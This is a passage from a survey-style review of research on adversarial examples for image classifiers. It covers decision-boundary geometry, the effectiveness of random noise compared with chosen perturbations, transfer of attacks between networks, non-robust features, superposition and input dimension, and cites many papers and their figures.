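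Recent work still treats rarity as a feature of adversarial examples. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) defines an "adversarial volume" between a network's boundary and a perfect classifier's, and argues that this volume must be very small because otherwise a few samples of random noise would find an attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the region for a particular wrong label may take up only a small part of the input space, which makes it harder to prove that an attacker can always reach it.

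*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) seems to point the other way. It argues that if the set of images a network assigns to a category has 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the set fills nearly all of image space, so any image outside it must lie close to it. In a simulation with randomly placed ellipsoids, the squared distance to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when it had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. But a set with many dimensions can have very little volume, and ten categories that share no images cannot each fill most of the space. A squared distance of 50 is also a distortion of about 0.13, roughly twenty times the distortion that fooled AlexNet in 2013. The simulation shows why a region with more dimensions lies closer, but it does not by itself produce perturbations too small to see.

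The small share makes it hard to chart a whole region. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) try to do this in *ATLAS-AL*, using only a classifier's output probabilities. Their program fits a statistical model that predicts which inputs will fool the classifier, and corrects it with a second model trained on the first one's errors. It then samples at the estimated edge of the region and inside it. They first tested it on artificial functions of 100 variables, with the target region set to fill 5% of the space. With 650 queries, the program's model of one such function correctly identified 23% of the region's points, up from 9% without the correction. On image classifiers from MNIST to ImageNet, it collected a more representative set of adversarial examples than three rival methods, which search for one at a time.

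## Why does random noise seldom do what a small chosen change does?

Sampling at random around an image is a poor way to find adversarial examples, which is the main reason Szegedy and colleagues described them as lying in pockets. But random sampling does just as badly against a flat decision boundary, where the wrong label fills half of space and there are no pockets.

### Noise against a flat boundary

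Suppose an image with 784 pixels lies at distance δ from a flat boundary. Moving the image straight toward the boundary reduces that distance, while moving it in any of the 783 perpendicular directions does not change it. An attacker puts the whole perturbation into the one useful direction, so it needs only length δ to reach the boundary. Random noise of length R is spread over all 784 directions. The squares of its components add up to R², so a typical component is R/√784, or R/28.

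Over many noise patterns, the component toward the boundary follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of R/28. The label changes only when that component is larger than δ.

| Length of the noise | Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations | Share of noise patterns that cross |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 28 | practically none |
| 5δ | 5.6 | about 1 in 100 million |
| 10δ | 2.8 | 0.3% |
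| 17δ | 1.65 | 5% |
| 28δ | 1 | 16% |

However long the noise, at most 50% of random patterns cross the boundary, because half of them point away from it. For noise of a given length, crossing becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows. In a photograph with 150,528 inputs, noise of length R typically moves the image only R/388 toward or away from the boundary. If the boundary is a distance δ away, noise of length 28δ would cross it less than once in 10⁴³ tries.

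The failure of random sampling to find adversarial examples is therefore not evidence for pockets, or for the very small adversarial volume that *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* infers from it. The region beyond a flat boundary extends without limit, but it occupies only a small share of the space close to the image.

In the 2013 tests, noise about five times as long as the deliberate changes caused errors on up to 5% of training digits, far more than the 1 in 100 million in the table. The 2013 distances were averages and upper limits, so some digits probably lay much closer to the boundary. Small pockets would be even harder to hit than a flat boundary at the same distance, so they cannot explain the extra errors.

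### The √d theorem

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned this geometry into a theorem about linear classifiers with two categories. They compared two averages over the images. The first, ρ_adv, is the average distance to the boundary. For the second, ρ_unif, they drew the largest sphere around each image on which at most a share μ of the points get a different label, and averaged the radii. Their Theorem 5.3 covers any μ below 1/12:

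√d · ρ_adv / √(2 ln(2/μ)) ≤ ρ_unif ≤ √d · ρ_adv / √(1 − 12μ).

With μ fixed, robustness to noise therefore exceeds adversarial robustness by a factor that grows as √d. The proof considers a sphere of radius R centered on an image at distance δ from a flat boundary. The boundary cuts off a cap containing at most 2 exp(−δ²d/2R²) of the sphere's surface. Setting this bound equal to μ and solving for R gives the lower limit on robustness to noise, and a similar estimate of the smallest possible cap gives the upper limit.

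For 784 pixels and μ = 1%, the theorem puts the factor between 8.6 and 30. The bell-curve calculation gives 12, which is the square root of 784 (28) divided by 2.33. The 2.33 is there because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the factor on real images, which they had scaled to length 1. They used support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the categories. A linear one that told handwritten 4s from 5s had an adversarial robustness of 0.08 and a noise robustness of 0.97, which is about the length of the image itself. The factor was 12. For CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars, which have 3,072 inputs, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a factor of about 24, which matches the bell-curve calculation. Versions with quadratic and cubic boundaries, which the theorem does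 not cover, had factors of about 11 on the digits and 22 to 24 on the photographs.

They could not run this test on support vector machines with radial basis functions. Those classifiers often give one category "small pockets" and the other all the remaining space, so for one category no amount of noise may be enough to reach a 1% error rate. Real pockets behave this way under noise, whereas long enough noise always crosses a flat boundary in a good share of cases.

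### Curved boundaries and partly random attacks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied classifiers with curved boundaries, such as deep networks, and attacks that fall between random noise and the most effective direction. They picked m directions at random and looked for the smallest combination of them that changes the label. With m = 1, the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with m = d, the input dimension, the attack is an ordinary adversarial one.

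Since m random directions capture only about √(m/d) of any fixed direction, an attacker facing a flat boundary has to go √(d/m) times as far as with a free choice:

length needed ≈ √(d/m) · δ.

An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the smallest one, and this may still be hard to see in a photograph. When the attacker controls about 250 dimensions or more, the squared length is usually between 0.8 and 1.3 times its predicted value, but the range is much wider for a single random line.

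To extend the result to curved boundaries, they defined curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. The radius of the largest ball that fits everywhere is 1/κ, where κ is the curvature. A flat boundary has κ = 0, since balls of any size fit, and a sphere of radius r has κ = 1/r. The formula still holds to within a constant factor if

κδ ≤ 0.2 · m/d,

apart from a correction that is close to 1 for large m. The ratio m/d appears because a restricted attacker travels further, and a bend matters more over a longer distance. Over a distance D, a curved boundary departs from a flat one by about κD²/2. With D = √(d/m) · δ, the departure is small compared with δ only if κδ is small compared with m/d. For m = d/100, a ball with a radius of about 500δ would have to fit against the boundary at every point.

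The condition applies to the boundary between the image's own category and one nearby category at a time, so sharp corners where several categories meet do not violate it.

The researchers tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The table gives the measured length of the restricted perturbation divided by the predicted length, so 1 means perfect agreement.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
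|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The averages hide some variation. For MNIST at m = d/100, which leaves only about eight directions, the standard deviation was 0.34.

In another demonstration, the perturbation had to be a combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. The image had 228 times as many pixel values as there were directions the perturbation could take, so the formula predicts that it must be about 15 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The altered photograph still looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

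The close agreement suggests that the boundaries have little curvature, but Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They plotted two-dimensional slices instead, and the boundaries were nearly straight except at the corners.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, later measured the boundary's curvature directly near CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the perpendicular direction in which it was next closest, and so on. The boundary curved notably more within the space spanned by these adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Random directions mostly miss this curvature, which explains why a formula that assumes a flat boundary can work so well for a network whose boundary is curved.

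Paiton and colleagues also drew random directions from inside the adversarial subspaces, which had up to 50 dimensions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. These distances cover only the directions in which the boundary lay within the legal range of pixel values, which were at least 40% of those sampled for the ordinary network. A random choice can therefore work well if it excludes the thousands of directions that don't help reach the boundary.

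### One variable for budget and dimension

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how often attacks succeed when the perturbation is restricted to a random subspace. They used projected gradient descent on three networks, the largest a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each image they drew a new subspace, using either a random selection of pixel values or a random set of perpendicular directions, and they varied its dimension m and the permitted perturbation size ε.

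The success rate depended almost entirely on ε · m/d for the max norm and on ε · √(m/d) for the L2 norm. When the researchers plotted success against these quantities, the curves for different values of m nearly coincided. To succeed as often, an attacker limited to a tenth of the pixel values thus needs 10 times the ε under the max norm, but only about 3.2 times under the L2 norm.

The same is true of a linear classifier. Its score can shift by up to ε times the L1 norm of the weights on the inputs that may change under a max-norm limit, or ε times their L2 norm under an L2 limit. A random tenth of the weights has about a tenth of the full L1 norm, but nearly a third of the full L2 norm. In general, a random fraction f of the weights allows about f^(1/q) of the full shift, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p identifies the norm that limits the change (2 for L2, infinity for the max norm).

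The pattern held only partly when p = 1, which limits the total size of all pixel changes. Against a linear classifier, the best attack under this limit puts the entire change on the pixel with the largest weight, so averages over many pixels no longer describe it.

Godfrey and colleagues concluded that their results further support the linearity explanation. The results are stronger evidence than a successful gradient attack would be, because the linear model predicts a specific formula that the data could have contradicted. They also compared their results with a rival formula from a 2019 analysis based on the geometry of high-dimensional volumes. For the L2 and max norms, that formula does not depend on m. They called it "not obviously consistent" with their data but did not reject it, because it came from a series of inequalities whose details could have been different. Their experiments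 covered only random subspaces, and an attacker who picks a subspace carefully can do better.

### Estimating the distance from errors under noise

The half-space calculation also works backwards. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise reveals how far away it is. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel. If it causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the boundary is

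δ = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1% it is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it does determine how long the noise is. In three dimensions, such noise has a typical length of 0.17. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 inputs, it has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

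*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing (2026)* uses the same relationship to test whether a function is a half-space classifier. If it is, the distance calculated from the weights exactly equals the distance inferred from noise. If the function is far from any half-space classifier but passes another check, the two distances differ by a detectable amount.

Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They found the σ at which the networks misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest misclassified point. Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. They concluded that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close to an image, given how often the networks fail under noise.

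Individual images matched less well. For the panda that was classified as a "miniature poodle" after noise was added, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But an attack that could choose any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. For the CIFAR-10 image that was classified as a "frog", the search found an error at 0.159. The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%. The error rate it reports is 0.21%, which gives a prediction of about 0.11.

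The formula fitted adversarially trained networks worst. On CIFAR-10, the nearest errors were further away than it predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise, so its boundary cannot be close to flat.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a particular boundary. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound is exact when the errors fill a half-space. In the example above, at least half of the noisy images would lie within 0.23 of an error for any classifier with the same error rate. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were close to the bound. The inequality applies to noisy images, so it does not guarantee an error near the clean photograph.

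### Classifiers that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied what happens when someone tests a classifier with random noise and finds nothing wrong. They proved that if a point lies at distance δ from a flat boundary and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius R, the chance of crossing is at most

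½ (1 − δ²/R²)^(d/2).

For fixed δ and R, this shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 3,072 inputs and R = 10δ, it is about 1 in 10 million.

They trained networks to tell pairs of categories apart and looked for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the network's label for each image. For each image where they found such a step, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that step. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks with all 1,000 categories. The table gives the results on test images. The first three rows show medians over several pairs of categories.

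| Images | Fooled by a gradient step | Of these, fooled by any of 2,000 noise patterns up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

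The networks look stable at the shorter lengths, but 41% is far more than the theorem allows if the gradient step measures the true distance, because 2,000 tries at 1 in 10 million each should almost never succeed. However, a single gradient step gives only an upper limit on the distance. If the boundary were flat and lay at 0.6 of the measured distance, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 2,000 noise patterns of the greatest length would cross it. So the CIFAR-10 result does not require a strange boundary.

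Sutton and colleagues argue that methods that use random noise to certify a classifier's robustness may need exponentially many samples, but Ford and colleagues estimated distances from ordinary amounts of noise. The exponential bound applies when the noise length R stays fixed as the dimension d grows. Noise with a fixed standard deviation σ per pixel instead has a length of about σ√d, which keeps its useful component the same size. Testers can find errors to count with this longer noise, but they must assume that the boundary is nearly flat to work out where the closest error is.

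The typical distance between the images and the boundary matters too. Sutton and colleagues modeled two categories as the two halves of a ball, with the boundary running between them. When the number of dimensions d is large, nearly all the volume of a half-ball lies close to its flat face, at distances of about 1/√d. The component of the noise that points toward the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so random noise keeps causing errors however many dimensions there are. When the researchers separated the halves by a small fixed gap, the chance of an error under noise fell exponentially with the dimension. An attacker could still fool the classifier on most images with a perturbation slightly longer than the distance from the boundary to the nearest half.

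## Why are different models fooled by the same images?

The transfer experiments of 2013 had shown that separately trained networks share errors, which should not happen if the errors were accidents of each network's own curvature. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that models that misclassify the same altered image often agree on the wrong label, which is even harder to explain. A digit has nine wrong labels, so two models that picked among them at random would agree about 11% of the time. If overfitting made networks bend unpredictably between their training images, they should not agree more often than that.

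### The reference linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the shared errors and the shared labels separately. For the errors, they argued that a perturbation should fool a model if it is long enough and points partly along the model's gradient, so one that fools a first model has a fair chance of fooling a second. Tramèr and colleagues later found that two networks shared about 25 adversarial directions, which fits this idea.

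"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that different models give an adversarial example the same wrong label because neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. This classifier would have roughly the same weights whichever part of the training data it was trained on, because learning algorithms generalize. If the weights are stable, the most damaging perturbation and the wrong label it leads to are stable too.

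"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests whether a deep maxout network behaves like a linear classifier by giving the network's adversarial examples to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear, and an RBF network, which is not. If it does, softmax regression should repeat the maxout network's wrong labels more often than the RBF network does.

| Model | Repeated the maxout network's wrong label, all its mistakes | Repeated it, only where both models erred |
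|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Softmax regression did agree more often, but the 54.6% and 16.0% figures exaggerate the difference. The RBF network was right more often, and a model that labels an altered image correctly cannot repeat the maxout network's mistake. Softmax regression erred on about 65% of the images that fooled the maxout network (54.6 divided by 84.6), and the same calculation gives 29% for the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that these unequal error rates largely drove the first comparison.

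Counting only the images on which both models erred removes that effect, but each comparison then uses a different set of images. The RBF network's 54.3% is also surprisingly high for a model meant as the nonlinear contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network must be partly linear, since it repeated softmax regression's label 53.6% of the time. A simpler possible explanation is that some digits look alike. Any model that misclassifies a 4 may well label it a 9, so even unrelated models could agree about half the time. In that case only the gap between 54% and 85% is evidence about linearity.

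They said the hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that models share, but that a significant proportion of these mistakes are consistent with linear behavior as a major cause.

Tramèr and colleagues later tried an attack that used no model. They calculated the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and moved every test digit an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. The correct labels were still obvious to people, although some images had a faint trace of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98% or more to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. The difference between two class averages is the weight vector of a simple linear classifier, so these results are close to what the 2014 hypothesis predicts, though the convolutional network fits the prediction least.

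### Larger networks with different gradients

Results on photographs were less favorable. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets, a family of very deep networks. Images altered to fool one network, with a typical change of 23 of the 255 brightness steps, fooled each of the others in 61% to 95% of cases.

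When Liu and colleagues aimed for a particular unrelated label, other networks gave that label in at most 4% of cases. This is a harder test than the one in 2014, which did not aim for a particular label. But they also found that the input gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. They concluded that the 2014 account does not hold for ImageNet networks, because the gradients would point in similar directions if the networks all resembled one linear classifier.

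Yet the networks' decision boundaries lay close together. Liu and colleagues mapped the region around a photograph of an anemone fish, using VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other, and found that the boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first mistook the fish for an "orange". Only VGG-16's map had a small hole inside the correctly labelled region. This hole is the kind of pocket people imagined in 2013, and the adversarial images inside it do not transfer to the other networks.

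Perturbations aimed at four networks at once made a fifth give the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, though they were somewhat larger than perturbations aimed at a single network. So some directions lead several ImageNet networks to the same wrong label, but following the gradient of a single network is a poor way to find them.

### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how perturbations can transfer between models whose gradients differ. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model trains a substitute, or surrogate, and attacks that instead. Let ĝ be the surrogate's input gradient and g the target's. The best perturbation of L2 length ε against the surrogate is εĝ/‖ĝ‖. If the target's loss is nearly linear over that distance, it rises by

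ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target could raise its loss by ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the share of the damage that carries over. Demontis and colleagues call it gradient alignment.

The formula helps to explain the ImageNet results. Two gradients at an angle of 84 degrees have a cosine of 0.1, so a perturbation made for one network must be ten times as long to affect the other as much as one made for it. Liu and colleagues could fool a single network with changes of less than 2 brightness steps, but those transferred poorly, and the changes that transferred well were more than ten times as large. Random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.1 would still show that two networks had much in common.

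Besides alignment, the damage depends on ‖g‖, the steepness of the target's loss, and on how much the surrogate's loss changes from one training set to another. If that loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of the surrogate that the target lacks.

Demontis and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits for each target and a separate 5,900 for each surrogate. When a surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the target's, attacks transferred from it tended to do more damage, relative to attacks made directly on the target. Strongly regularized surrogates, whose functions are smoother, worked better than weakly regularized ones, even when trained on a fifth of the data. The main results also held for Android malware detectors.

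In these experiments, digits altered to fool other models often also fooled a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Aligned gradients can't explain this, because a random forest has no gradient. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in every tree.

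Gradient alignment extends the linear account by replacing the claim that all networks resemble the same classifier with a quantity that one can measure for any two models. It still assumes that the loss is nearly linear near the image, and it does not explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two pixels in the center of images of 3s and 7s, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify every image correctly. Before the alteration, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small changes still fooled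 each model, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Whether errors transfer therefore depends on which patterns in the data the models have learned to use.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made such patterns the main explanation. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if its value is correlated with the right label, and robust if it stays correlated after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Useful features that are not robust help a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn these features along with the robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and an attack on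 those features will fool both.

To test this, they picked a target label for each training image and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label. They then relabelled the image with the target, so nearly all the training data looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
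|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one fixed wrong label per original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had been meaningless noise specific to the first network, the second network could not have learned from them how to classify normal photographs.

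*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) gives a partial alternative explanation, that the perturbations could also contain faint traces of robust features. These might account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment. This explanation is weaker for the experiment with fixed wrong labels, because what a person sees in the pictures is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do badly on the test images.

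Ilyas and colleagues also connected the result to transfer by training five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled in the fixed way. The designs that learned the most from these images were the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, but Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found further support for the connection. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models, and a network could not learn to classify from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore flaws of a particular network, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these "adversarial bugs" as a separate category. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features may not be the only cause.

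They place the cause in the data instead of the model. In another experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to build training images that contained mainly the features it relied on. Ordinary training on those images produced fairly robust classifiers, so they argued that the vulnerability does not come from a particular type of model. This explanation of the shared errors replaces the one based on a reference linear classifier. It is compatible with the 2014 arithmetic on how a small change can move a model's output so far, and it offers a reason for different models' gradients to align.

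### Features that share directions

A third group of explanations looks at how networks store what they learn. ResNet-18 has to tell 1,000 ImageNet categories apart using a final layer of 512 units. There is no room for 1,000 perpendicular directions in 512 dimensions, so some categories must have overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then reading off feature j gives

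aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

Interference is the sum of the other features' effects on a reading. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image. An attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly, each with the sign that pushes the reading the same way. This is the 2014 linearity argument applied to features instead of pixels.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a method for varying superposition directly in a real network.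 They also had to estimate superposition indirectly, from how well a second network could separate ResNet18's activity into individual features. These experiments mostly address why networks are fragile at all, rather than why different networks fail on the same images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied transfer directly using an artificial task. Each input number was evidence for one category, and the right label was the category with the largest total. The networks had fewer hidden units than categories, so the directions representing the categories had to overlap. The best attack depends only on the lengths of these directions and the angles between them, so two networks have the same weaknesses if one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's.

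Correlations in the data determined how similar the arrangements were. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its categories differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the categories in a ring, networks with different random seeds learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

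The evidence from images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the category scores. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between categories predicted an attack's side effects on the other categories' scores well when this layer had two units (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The two-unit network was only 59% accurate, so the effect was strongest in a network too inaccurate for practical use. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, this analysis covers only overlaps in the final layer, not features inside the network.

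Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as a refinement of the linear one. Linear behavior lets an attacker use the gradient, but the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive. Their main artificial network was entirely linear, yet 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when it had as many hidden units as categories.

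## Are linear classifiers with many inputs always easy to fool?

Stevinson and colleagues' result suggests that linear behavior is not always enough to make a model fragile. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin had disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behavior is enough when a model has many inputs. They argued that extra inputs do not make a linear classifier easier to fool, that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and that the changes that fool linear classifiers on MNIST look nothing like the ones that fool deep networks on photographs.

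### Enlarged digits

In the 2014 argument, ε stays fixed while the shift it causes in the score, εmn, grows with the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the score w·x is also a sum of n products. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows, the score grows in proportion to the shift.

To illustrate this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. A linear support vector machine misclassified 2.7% of the test digits at each size. They then moved the digits along the weight vector until 99% were misclassified, which took an L2 length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives distortions of 0.164 and 0.155, so the change was about as visible in the large digits as in the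 small ones, even though the large ones had 51 times as many inputs.

### When the score keeps pace with the shift

Whether this result is general depends on how the products wᵢxᵢ add up. The smallest max-norm change that reaches the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. If the weights keep their typical size, ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. The score |w·x| also grows in proportion to n if the products have a nonzero average, because each new pixel then tends to add a little evidence for the same label. If the products are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, they mostly cancel, and the score grows only like √n.

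The table compares the two cases for weights of size 0.1.

| Products wᵢxᵢ | Score, 784 inputs | ε needed | Score, 150,528 inputs | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of +0.005 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 753 | 0.05 |
| +0.05 or −0.05 at random | about 1.4 | 0.018 | about 19 | 0.0013 |

In the first row, the extra inputs don't help the attacker. In the second, the attacker needs to change a photograph by only a third of one brightness step per pixel. The difference comes from the angle between the image and the weights. If the cosine of that angle stays the same as n grows, the ε an attacker needs also stays the same. If the cosine falls like 1/√n, as it does for random directions, the required ε falls at the same rate.

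Enlarging a smooth image is a special case of the first row. Copying each pixel and its weight into a b by b block multiplies both the score and the adversarial shift by b², because the new pixels have the same values as the old ones. Interpolation has nearly the same effect. A support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so smooth images give it smooth weights. Tanay and Griffin therefore multiplied the number of pixels by 51 while hardly changing the number of ways the digits could differ. Their experiment shows that extra inputs can be harmless, but it does not cover inputs that add new detail or weights that are not smooth.

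With random weights, by contrast, enlarging the digits makes the classifier easier to fool. Suppose each weight is drawn independently and is b times smaller than before, to allow for the b² times as many inputs. The weights within a block partly cancel and add up to about as much as the single old weight did, so the score keeps its typical size. But the sum of the absolute weights is b times larger, so the shift an attacker can cause is also b times larger.

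### Networks at the start of training

Deep networks start out with weights of this random kind. Engineers draw the starting weights at random and make them smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out what this means for an attacker. With n inputs, the variance of each weight is proportional to 1/n, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√n. A max-norm attack on a single unit then shifts its output by about

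ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to n because they assumed that the weights stay the same size as n increases. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate to √n. This also resolves the objection about a constant ratio, because the unit's ordinary output does not grow with n.

They proved the same growth for ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, whatever the network's depth or layout. The L1 norm of the input gradient grows like √n, while its L2 norm does not depend on n. L2 attacks still become more effective as n grows, because the same change per pixel has a greater L2 length in a larger image. The proof applies only to untrained networks and does not cover residual networks such as ResNets, which have connections that skip layers.

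To see whether training removes the effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained convolutional networks with similar structures and equal numbers of weights on each size. Accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n after training, and networks trained on larger images were easier to fool with changes of at most a fifth of a brightness step. Adversarial training weakened this trend, and strong enough attacks during training eliminated it at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

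Enlarging images made ordinary deep networks, but not a linear support vector machine, more fragile. A likely reason is that copied pixels are always identical to their neighbors, so training does little to remove the initial random differences between neighboring weights. An attacker can use those differences because an attacked image does not have to be smooth.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, discuss a similar explanation from earlier work but doubt that it is the main one, because the leftover starting weights lose their influence if training runs to convergence. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on data in low-dimensional clusters that are each shifted slightly in directions that carry no information. Such a network uses these shifts to classify. It classifies new data correctly, but the perturbation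 needed to fool it shrinks as the gap widens between the number of inputs and the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and for the max norm it shrinks toward zero. The gap is large for real images. Different methods put the local dimension of MNIST between 13 and 38, out of 784. On this account, extra resolution that adds no useful detail makes a network more vulnerable.

### Blaming the data instead

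Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the classifiers, since sharper images should be easier to classify. Other researchers thought the number of dimensions matters because it affects the geometry of the data, whether or not the model is linear.

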